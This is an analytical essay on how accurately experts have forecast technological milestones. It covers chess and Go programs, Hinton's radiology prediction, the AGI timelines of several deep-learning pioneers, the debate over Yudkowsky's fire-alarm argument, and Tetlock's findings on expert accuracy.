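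On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis. They wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. A version in English was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge called it unreadable.

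Hardly any mathematicians seem to have published a date for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the best record comes from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast date on Metaculus was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. The July forecast, made four months before the announcement, was still at least 13 years too late.

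There was little visible progress to extrapolate from. In August Claude made an advance on a related question about primes, but Scientific American reported in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the Riemann hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved", which may well have been true. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. As with fission, the crucial idea appeared only shortly before the result it led to.

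Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Anybody forecasting when AI would prove the hypothesis *alone* could therefore say that it has not happened yet.

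### When the errors changed direction

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averbakh, 1963: machine competes with grandmasters | about 35 years | 25 years | 1.4 |
| McCarthy, 1968: program beats Levy | 10 years | 21 years | 0.48 |
| Levy's graph, 1986: champion strength | 8 years | 11 years | 0.73 |
| Kasparov, 1988: no grandmaster loses before 2000 | at least 12 years | 10 months | at least 14 |
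| Berliner, 1989: machine stronger than the champion | 3 years | 8 years | 0.36 |
| Survey median, 1989: champion loses | about 11 years | 8 years | 1.4 |
| Levy, 1989: champion loses | 25 years | 8 years | 3.1 |
| Hyatt, 1993: champion loses | 17 to 27 years | 4 years | 4 to 6 |
| Hut, 1997: computer wins at Go | 100 years or more | 18 to 19 years | at least 5.4 |
| Hsu, 2007: computer wins at Go | about 10 years | 8½ years | 1.2 |
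| Coulom, 2014: computer wins at Go without a head start | about 10 years | 1½ years (Fan Hui) or 2 years (Lee) | 6 or 5 |
| Tao, 2023: reliable co-author | 3 years | about 3 years | about 1 |
| Tao, 2024: FrontierMath resists AI | at least 3 years | under 2 years | at least 1.6 |

No forecast made after 2012 put a result much too early, but the change had begun before then. Most forecasts from 1988 onward put results too late, including Hut's, made fifteen years before neural networks took over image recognition. The exceptions between 1986 and 1989 are Levy's graph and the forecasts by Berliner and Hsu, who both built chess machines.

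The table favours this pattern, because it includes only milestones that computers have now reached.

### P versus NP

Nearly all experts believe P ≠ NP, the famous conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, but nobody has proved it. After AI produced a run of new results in this field in the autumn of 2026, two of the field's best-known researchers drew opposite conclusions about how soon a proof would come. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow (December 2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, kept to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

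Aaronson and Fortnow agree about the answer and have seen the same results. Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof, and Hyatt took a similar view of the problem of pawns in chess. Aaronson is judging by the speed of recent progress, as McCarthy may have done in 1968. In the week after the Riemann proof, gamblers raised their estimate of the chance of a solution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a year or a probability, so a proof in 2040 would probably show that Fortnow was wrong, but it would not confirm Aaronson's forecast.

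## The deep-learning pioneers, 2016 to 2026

In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, had worked on deep learning for decades and later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The ten years ended in the autumn of 2026, so this is one of the few forecasts by a living AI pioneer to have reached its deadline.

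### Radiologists ten years later

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and recalls that nobody on stage objected, though Bengio and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, were both there. A video of it has since circulated widely, according to The Decoder. Hinton repeated the remark to an interviewer, and by March 2017 radiologists were arguing about it on a forum run by the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2017), where one of them suggested that everyone check back in five years.

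Later accounts of Hinton's prediction make it stronger than the original. Fortune (2026) gives the limit as ten years "at most", but Hinton had said "it might be ten years". He now recalls predicting that radiologists would have stopped reading scans after about five years, which is a stronger claim than that a machine would read them better. He also remembers making the remark in a lecture at a hospital and did not think he had made it in public. He did say it at a hospital, but Data Skeptic places the famous version at the 2016 conference.

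Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would want, and what regulators and insurers would allow.

On some narrow tasks the prediction came true early. In January 2020 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their program had beaten six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. A Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women then tested AI in real screening. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the rest, a program marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% less reading. That group also had 12% fewer cancers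 appear between screenings, according to results published in 2026. The trial supports using AI with a radiologist, but it does not show that AI can work alone, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

Reading every kind of scan proved much harder. The writer Deena Mousa, in an article that Gans quotes, explains that most radiology products look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. General-purpose models can process any type of image, but in 2025 they were still less accurate than radiologists. On a set of 50 difficult cases published that September, qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and OpenAI's GPT-5 30%. About two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%. With scores rising this quickly, these results are a poor guide to what the models of December 2026 can do. Hinton's five-year date was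 too early for general scan reading, with a wait ratio of at most 0.55, and he probably missed the ten-year date too.

Hinton's advice was wrong. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, by Mousa's figures. The Mayo Clinic employed 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice in 2016, they would have run out of new radiologists around 2021, while the number of scans was growing.

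Mousa estimates that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. If AI did all of the diagnosis, and the rest of their work grew in proportion to the number of scans, each radiologist could handle 50% more scans. A 50% rise in scanning would then keep them all employed.

In May 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that his prediction about radiologists had been too broad. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said that cheaper reading had led doctors to order more scans, and that he had not known enough about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days alone interpreting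 scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he no longer gives a date.

Radiologists, who knew the job better than Hinton, had doubted his forecast. DOTmed, a medical equipment site, quoted some who thought that fitting AI into their work would take years more. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, said in 2025, "But would it replace radiologists? We didn't think so," according to New Savanna (2025). Callstrom was speaking with hindsight, and radiologists had a stake in the answer. Better evidence of foresight comes from a 2018 book in which Gans and two other economists listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

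### How Hinton and Bengio came to "5 to 20 years"

Hinton was confident about radiology but thought human-level AI was very far away. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that it would come "no sooner than 2070". When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

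Counted from 2023, his old range of 30 to 50 years ran from 2053 to 2073, and his new range of 5 to 20 years ran from 2028 to 2043, so the two do not overlap. At least one range was much too narrow or left out the possibility he later thought most likely.

Hinton gave two main reasons for changing his mind. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he thought required real understanding. He had also been trying to design computers that used as little power as the brain, and this work led him to think that digital machines have an advantage over brains. Many copies of a program can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, as Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* describes. The Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026) adds that the work of his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had earlier shown him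 how fast the field was progressing.

Most of this evidence was already public when Hinton changed his forecast. Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes a year earlier, in April 2022, although hardly anybody outside the company could use the model. Hinton's second reason was a new interpretation of old facts. Programmers had always known that digital programs can be copied, and Google had trained many copies of a network in parallel since about 2012. Amateur forecasters on the site Metaculus had brought their dates for general AI forward sharply in the spring of 2022, about a year before Hinton changed his.

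Bengio changed his forecast after using ChatGPT, which was released to the public in November 2022. By his own account, he spent the first weeks looking for its weaknesses. In August 2023 he wrote that he now expected human-level AI in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", rather than in decades to centuries. He admitted that he had been slow to accept the dangers partly because he wanted to feel good about his life's work. This could explain why two people who understood neural networks so well reacted late to public evidence.

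Hinton and Bengio have been close colleagues for decades and gave the same range within about three months of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. They also differed in confidence. Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that there was "a probability of half" that people would have to confront an AI trying to take over in 5 to 20 years. This is far below Bengio's 90%, though Hinton was describing a different milestone from human-level AI.

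Hinton's range has since moved in different directions with different audiences. In April 2025 he said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected, citing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, as one example (Nolan 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). At a conference that August he told CNN that "a reasonable bet" was still 5 to 20 years. He had given the same range two years earlier, so the expected date had slipped by two years. But Worth reported from the same conference that he gave "maybe five, maybe ten years" until AI surpasses people in most domains. According to a summary in Puresource News, he told an audience in New York around the start of June 2026 that AI would overtake the best mathematicians within a decade. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis that November suggests that a decade was too long.

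*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hinton was telling audiences that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was closer than he had ever believed. He said he had been talking of perhaps ten years, then heard the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano say it might be 18 months, which scared him. Christiano also told the audience at those lectures that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The Danish newspaper B.T. ran the story under a headline in which the Nobel-winning professor, Hinton, warns that AI will kill us in three years (Sanganee, 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*). The headline attributed Christiano's three-year figure to the more famous Hinton, much as the astronomer's remark about space travel had been attributed to a more famous man.

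Some of Hinton's other recent figures are deadlines for preparing, not dates for human-level AI. In October he told *The Guardian* that people have "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*), and Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he thought governments might have one or two years left to prepare regulation. In November he told Channel 4 News that AI was close to improving itself without human help, but he gave no date (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

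Bengio has lately been less willing to name years. On a panel in November 2025 he said that AI might work at the level of an employee in about five years if the trend in the length of tasks it can do continued, but that he would rather stay agnostic. In September 2026 he and Hinton joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI (Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*).

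### Legg, Hassabis and Sutton

Shane Legg, who co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind, has kept almost the same date for longer than anyone else in this group. In June 2011 an interviewer asked him when human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, assuming no global catastrophe, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. In December 2025 he wrote that he had publicly held the same prediction since 2009, "a 50% chance we'll see AGI by 2028". By then he was using AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a "minimal" version, an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can.

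Legg has said that he formed this view around 2001, after reading the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially for decades, which would make learning programs more valuable and draw more researchers to them. That growth occurred, so he had no reason to change his view. Like Gordon Moore, he extrapolated measurable quantities, but he also had to assume that enough computing power and data would lead to intelligence.

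He was less consistent about the spread of his forecast. At the end of 2011 he gave it as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the late side, with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the most likely year) of 2025. If the distribution starts at the date he wrote, these imply a median of about 2027 and an 80% range of 2021 to 2036. Six months earlier, his 80% range had been about twice as wide, from 2018 to 2050.

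Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder and the head of Google DeepMind, says they started the company in 2010 expecting a project of about twenty years. In May 2023 he said that human-level AI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In July 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by 2030, and he kept that estimate in January 2026. He thinks today's methods may need another breakthrough or two, because models don't keep learning after training and can fail at simple problems while solving hard ones. One of his tests is to train a model only on what people knew around 1900 and see whether it comes up with relativity.

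In a talk around 2016, Sutton, of the University of Alberta, gave a 25% chance that by 2030 we would understand intelligence well enough to build minds that rival our own. He gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never happen. Few other forecasters in this history have allowed that it might never happen. In a September 2025 interview, he called language models a dead end because they imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

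| Forecaster and date | What would arrive | When | Stated confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | human-level machine intelligence | by 2018, 2028 or 2050 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2018 passed without it |
| Legg, December 2011 | "proto-AGI" | by end of 2019 | none | missed |
| Hinton, 2015 | human-level AI, undefined | 2070 or later | none | open, abandoned |
| Sutton, about 2016 | minds that rival ours | by 2030 or 2040, or never | 25%, 50%, 10% | open |
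| Hinton, May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | "without much confidence" | open |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | human-level AI | a few years, maybe by 2033 | none | open |
| Bengio, August 2023 | human-level AI | 2028 to 2043 | 90% | open |
| LeCun, October 2024 | human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", with a long tail | none | open |
| Hassabis, July 2025 and January 2026 | all human cognitive abilities | by 2030 | 50% | open |
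| Hinton, August 2025 | AI ahead of people in most domains | 2030 to 2035 | none | open |
| Legg, December 2025 | minimal AGI | by 2028 | 50% | open |
| Hinton, November 2026 | AI smarter than people | perhaps by 2036 | none | open |

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level AI, however large they grow. He wants systems that learn by watching the world, predict what will happen in terms of objects and actions, and plan by simulating the results. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to found a company that is building such "world models", so he now has a financial stake in their success, as Hassabis and Legg have in the success of Google's models.

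One of his arguments compares a language model with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The largest language models train on roughly as much data, in the form of text, as a child takes in through the eyes. Reading that text would take a person hundreds of thousands of years. LeCun concludes that text is a poor substitute for seeing. In early 2024 he had used a figure ten times higher for the data rate of the optic nerves, which gave the child about fifty times as much data as the models. A common objection is that people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent. Most of what the eye sends is also repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

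Another argument is about errors. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of leading the answer astray, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is

$$(1 - e)^n$$

With $e$ at 1% and 500 tokens, that is about 0.7%. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot correct them. Since late 2024, the leading models have written thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. They often catch their own mistakes, and the extra length makes them more accurate on hard problems.

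In January 2022 LeCun also said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. Hubert Dreyfus had similarly underestimated what digital computers could do.

Hinton replies that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what the words mean. Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AI needs a better model of the physical world, but expects language models to be part of the final system. Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about whether human intelligence is general. In December 2025 LeCun wrote that it is highly specialised and that "general intelligence" is nonsense. Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect", arguing that brains are general learners in principle, even though no finite system can be the best at everything.

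Hinton and LeCun are much closer on dates. In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer because in AI it almost always does. A decade is well within Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years. Sutton shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. We therefore cannot infer much about when a pioneer expects human-level AI from his opinion of today's methods.

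### Which of these forecasts have come due

Nearly all the main forecast dates are still in the future. The ranges Hinton and Bengio gave in 2023 begin in 2028. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, both men will have predicted it too late, although people will probably remember them for warning that it was close.

Legg's forecast of "proto-AGI" is the clearest miss. At the end of 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, came closest in May 2022, but it could not process sound. If Gato counts, the wait ratio is about 0.77. One outcome is not enough to judge the 10% chance he gave human-level AI by 2018.

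LeCun correctly predicted in October 2024 that human-level AI would not come in the next year or two. By October 2026, no machine could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He made a riskier forecast at Davos in January 2025, saying that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. That forecast has three years left to run, and the leading companies still use the models this way.

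Hinton's forecast for 2026 is almost impossible to judge. In December 2025 he said that AI would improve further in the coming year and be able to "replace many other jobs" (Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). AI did improve, but he did not say how many jobs, and AI could become able to do a job without employers using it to replace workers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "all of his predictions have been wrong", including Hinton's figure of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Huang was right about the radiologists' jobs, but it is too early to judge a forecast about the coming decades. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk, not predicting anything specific. He has also compared forecasting AI to looking into fog and said that he can see clearly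 only a year or two ahead, so by his own account his ten-year estimate reaches further than he can see.

Several of these forecasts will be hard to settle even when their dates arrive, because "smarter than people" doesn't define a test. Legg has proposed one of the few workable procedures. The machine first attempts a large set of mental tasks that ordinary people can do. If it passes, a team spends months looking for another such task that it fails. If they can't find one, he would call it AGI.

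## What the cases share and where they differ

The table orders sixteen forecasts from the earlier sections, starting with those that expected much too long a wait. Kelvin, Newcomb and Rutherford do not appear because they gave no dates from which to calculate a wait ratio.

| Forecast | Forecaster's standing | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait ratio | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: men will fly | insider, then little known | 50 years | 2 to 3 years | 17 to 25 | none |
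| Kasparov, 1988: computer beats a grandmaster | eminent at chess, not computing | at least 12 years | 10 months | at least 14 | none |
| Coulom, 2014: computer wins at Go without a head start | leading insider | about 10 years | 1½ or 2 years | 6 or 5 | none |
| Hut, 1997: computer wins at Go | eminent in astrophysics | 100 years or more | 18 to 19 years | at least 5.4 | none |
| Hyatt, 1993: computer beats the chess champion | leading insider | 17 to 27 years | 4 years | 4 to 6 | none |
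| Vernadsky, 1922: control of atomic energy | eminent in mineralogy | "near future" to 100 years | 20 years | up to 5 | none |
| Tao, 2024: FrontierMath resists AI | eminent in mathematics | at least 3 years | under 2 years | at least 1.6 | none |
| Moore, 1965: 65,000 components on a chip | leading insider | 10 years | about 11 years | 0.9 | none |
| Turing, 1950: success in a five-minute game | eminent insider | about 50 years | 64 or 75 years | 0.78 or 0.67 | none |
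| Hinton, 2016: AI beats radiologists at reading scans | eminent in AI, not medicine | 5 years (he allowed 10) | over 9 years | at most 0.55 for the 5 years | none |
| McCarthy, 1968: program beats Levy | eminent insider | 10 years | 21 years | 0.48 | none |
| Cockcroft, January 1958: fusion power | eminent insider | 10 to 50 years | 68.9 years, not reached | at most 0.15 to 0.73 | none |
| Bhabha, 1955: useful fusion energy | eminent in atomic energy | up to 20 years | 71 years, not reached | at most 0.28 | none |
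| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | leading insiders | 10 years | 39½ years | 0.25 | "unless the rules bar it" |
| Archdeacon and others, 1906: France surpasses the Wrights | insiders | 3 months | 2 or 2¾ years | 0.12 or 0.09 | none |
| US fusion planners, 1976: demonstration reactor | insiders | 22 years | 50 years, not reached | lapsed | full budgets |

Eight of the forecasts put the event too early and six put it too late. Vernadsky's range contained the actual date, and the 1976 plan lapsed when it was not funded. A typical late forecast predicted a wait about five times as long as the actual one. A typical early forecast predicted a little over a third of the actual wait, if we use Cockcroft's best guess of about twenty years as his forecast. The typical error in both groups was roughly fifteen years.

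Much of this pattern comes from when people made their forecasts. Apart from Hut, everyone who was too pessimistic spoke within about four years of the event, when almost any date would have been too late. Someone who knew nothing and answered "twenty years" every time would have missed in the same direction as the real forecaster in 11 of the 14 cases.

### Insiders and outsiders

Too few of the forecasts that missed came from outsiders to support the popular generalisation that outsiders put dates too late and insiders put them too early. Leaving out Hinton, who was an insider in deep learning but an outsider in radiology, the generalisation fits 10 of the 13 misses, but the only outsiders among the 13 are Kasparov, Hut and Tao. The exceptions are Wright, Hyatt and Coulom, all insiders who were far too pessimistic.

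The people who gave no dates fit this pattern less well. Rutherford and Bohr knew more about the atom than almost anyone and doubted that people could use its energy. Hartree and Aiken worked with computers and thought a country would need only a few. Lewis Strauss, who promised electricity too cheap to meter, was a former banker.

The recent progress of an insider's own work is a better guide to whether their forecast was too early or too late. Wilbur Wright, Hyatt and Coulom all forecast too late a date. Wright made his forecast after a summer in which the brothers' glider lifted far less than they had calculated, Hyatt was stuck on a problem with one kind of pawn, and Go programs had made little recent progress when Coulom spoke. Simon, Newell and Bhabha forecast too early a date. Simon and Newell had a working program, and Bhabha had seen fission succeed quickly. This explanation is easy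 to fit to past cases, so it needs testing on forecasts that weren't chosen to illustrate it.

### Causes of error

Most of the pessimists treated the known methods as the only methods. Newcomb scaled up one design of flying machine, Rutherford based his calculations on proton beams, and Levy lost his endgame bets because he was thinking of programs that search forward. They were often right about the method they had in mind. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that such pessimists fix on a single route to a technology, although only one of many routes has to work. A route with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 35% chance of working, but ten independent routes with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance that at least one works.

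The weakest part of that sum is its assumption that the routes are independent. Fusion researchers have tried many kinds of magnetic machine and several kinds of laser over seventy years without producing a power station. Every design has to keep a plasma hot and dense for long enough, and every power station would have to compete on price.

Generalising from easy early success makes forecasts too optimistic. Simon and Newell extrapolated from short proofs to the chess championship, Bhabha from fission to fusion, and Hinton from networks that recognise images to the whole range of scans that radiologists read. Moore also extrapolated from a few good years, but he was right. He forecast the same quantity he had measured, while the others moved from one task to a harder one. That difference alone doesn't explain his success, because Intel's failed forecast of 10-gigahertz processors also extrapolated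 a single quantity.

Other errors came from misjudging demand, and most of these concerned how people would use a technology rather than when it would arrive. Hartree and Darwin did not foresee how much calculation people would want once it was cheap, and Chanute thought aeroplanes would never be commercial carriers. Hinton overlooked the extra scans that doctors would order. Bohr also misjudged demand when he doubted the bomb, because his doubts depended on what a government would pay for.

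Only one forecast, the American fusion plan of 1976, failed mainly because funding did not arrive as assumed, and its planners had stated that assumption. The National Ignition Facility, by contrast, received its funding and was still late.

Kasparov and Archdeacon do not fit any of these causes well. Kasparov was defending the superiority of grandmasters and Archdeacon the standing of French aviation, and their forecasts look more like boasts than estimates.

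### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, generalizes from two of these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everybody know at once that it is acceptable to leave. He argues that nothing will do this for AGI until somebody has built it.

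Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who said two years before the first flight that it was fifty years away, and Fermi, who was 90% sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible less than four years before he produced one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away. But he argues that the forecasters were in the same state of mind both times, roughly "I don't see how to do the thing", so their forecasts were weak evidence about the date. He adds that the timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, which outsiders cannot see. He concludes that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

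Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, one answered that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's long-range forecasts rested on no model at all. But the question was hard and nobody had prepared for it. The answer was also right, though only narrowly, since programs passed 80% in 2019.

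### Replies to it

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees that experts' denials deserve limited trust, but finds the famous cases less clear than they look. Wilbur may have made up his remark afterwards, misremembered it, or said it once in frustration. Mississippi State University quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he said that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime", and notes that Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, in the online companion to Yudkowsky's later book, uses the thousand-year figure. That figure would raise the wait ratio from about 20 to more than 300, so the largest error in the table is also one of the least certain.

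Fermi's ten percent was an estimate of whether, not when, and he gave it within weeks of learning that uranium could split. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off. That would be a timing forecast, but Yudkowsky admits he did not keep the citation. Someone replying to Aird fairly argued in Yudkowsky's favour that an expert who privately means ten percent but says "remote possibility" misleads the public as badly as a wrong forecast would.

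The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gave a more basic reply in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. That last forecast is far too long, but there is nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if a technology had a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, a reasonable person would keep expecting a fifty-year wait until the day it arrived. That person would also give it a 4% chance of arriving within two years, which Wright, if he meant what he said, was wrong to leave out.

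Research differs from rolling a die because people learn as they go. By October 1903 Wilbur was confident of success within weeks, and Fermi soon took the chain reaction seriously. In chess even the wider field anticipated the result, and the median answer in the 1989 survey was only three years late. So a breakthrough can look decades away shortly before it comes, but the cases do not show that it usually does.

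Sarah Constantin, who was working on applied machine learning, answered the point about hidden knowledge in the same comments. She wrote that new research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not expect if secret work were far ahead of published work. Her argument was reasonable in 2017 but is weaker now that the leading laboratories hold back their strongest models.

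Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm analogy. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks concern normally builds through evidence, discussion and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. Scientists and governments acted this way on the ozone layer and genetic engineering, without any single moment that convinced everyone. She also suggests that news such as "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem" works more like an alarm than a technical result does, because somebody else has taken responsibility for the judgment. If so, eminent people's forecasts may affect what the public does even when the dates are inaccurate.

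One reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that alarms may be rare for most risks, and that this may be the problem. Neither Grace nor the reader settles the forecasting question, but Grace's argument mainly makes it less urgent, because people who can respond to gradual evidence do not need to know the date.

### Counting the technologies that did not come

Anyone who looks at forecasts made just before a breakthrough will find mistaken pessimists, if there were any pessimists at the time. Suppose somebody had said every New Year's Day from 1809, when Cayley wrote that powered flight would come soon, to 1903 that it was at least twenty years away. The first 75 of those 95 forecasts would have been right and the last 20 wrong. The same forecast, repeated for any technology that eventually arrives, is right until the last twenty years before the technology arrives and wrong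 during them.

For fusion power, the same forecast made every New Year's Day from 1956 to 2006 would have been right all 51 times. Flight was less than five years away for 5 of 95 forecasts, or about 5%. Including the 66 fusion forecasts whose five years are up lowers this to 5 in 161, or about 3%. Two technologies are far too few to give a rate for AGI, but the calculation shows how much the rate can fall when we include one technology that hasn't arrived. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* responded to the Wright brothers example with "Where is the flying car I've been promised".

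The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the use of striking cases in a reply to Aird. He argued that if there have been only about a hundred important technologies, and aeroplanes and atomic bombs both took nearly everyone by surprise, the chance that the next one will do so is at least 2%, regardless of how those two were chosen. This is a good argument for taking precautions early, but it does not show that AGI is likely to arrive soon. The figure also depends on which technologies are counted among the hundred.

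Hand-picked failures are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Aird points out that someone looking for four such failures is about as likely to find them whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time. He also noticed that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use the same few cases, which may mean that clear ones are hard to find.

The table in this section has the same weakness. It has eight early forecasts and six late ones, but adding Wilbur Wright's 1906 forecast about his rivals, Turing's from 1952 and Levy's from 1989 would bring the late ones to nine. Ten of the sixteen rows concern computers or AI, so they are not independent. None of the sixteen forecasters attached a probability, so the table cannot show whether they were calibrated. It also cannot show whether eminence helped, because it does not compare eminent and ordinary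 people answering the same question at the same time.

A fairer sample would start from a list compiled for another purpose. Kokotajlo suggested using the sudden jumps in technical progress that Grace (2020) selected for how far they broke from past trends, and asked how many had surprised people at the time. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses forecasts from a well-known 1967 book, which were published before anyone could know which would fail.

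## Studies of status and forecasting accuracy

Researchers have compared eminent and less eminent people on the same questions in politics, medicine and ecology, but not on the arrival of a new technology over several decades. Most of the evidence on technology comes from people who scored old forecasts.

### Fame among political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each outcome a probability. Events they thought had almost no chance happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of those they thought certain did not happen. According to the think tank IFP, regional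 specialists were not much better than random guessing at predicting their own region's future. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most experts.

Doctorates and years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, but famous experts were less accurate. Those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Tetlock argued that journalists like people who apply one big idea to everything and rarely qualify what they say, and that such people forecast worse. Journalists may simply have picked experts who were already overconfident, so fame may not have damaged anyone's judgment.

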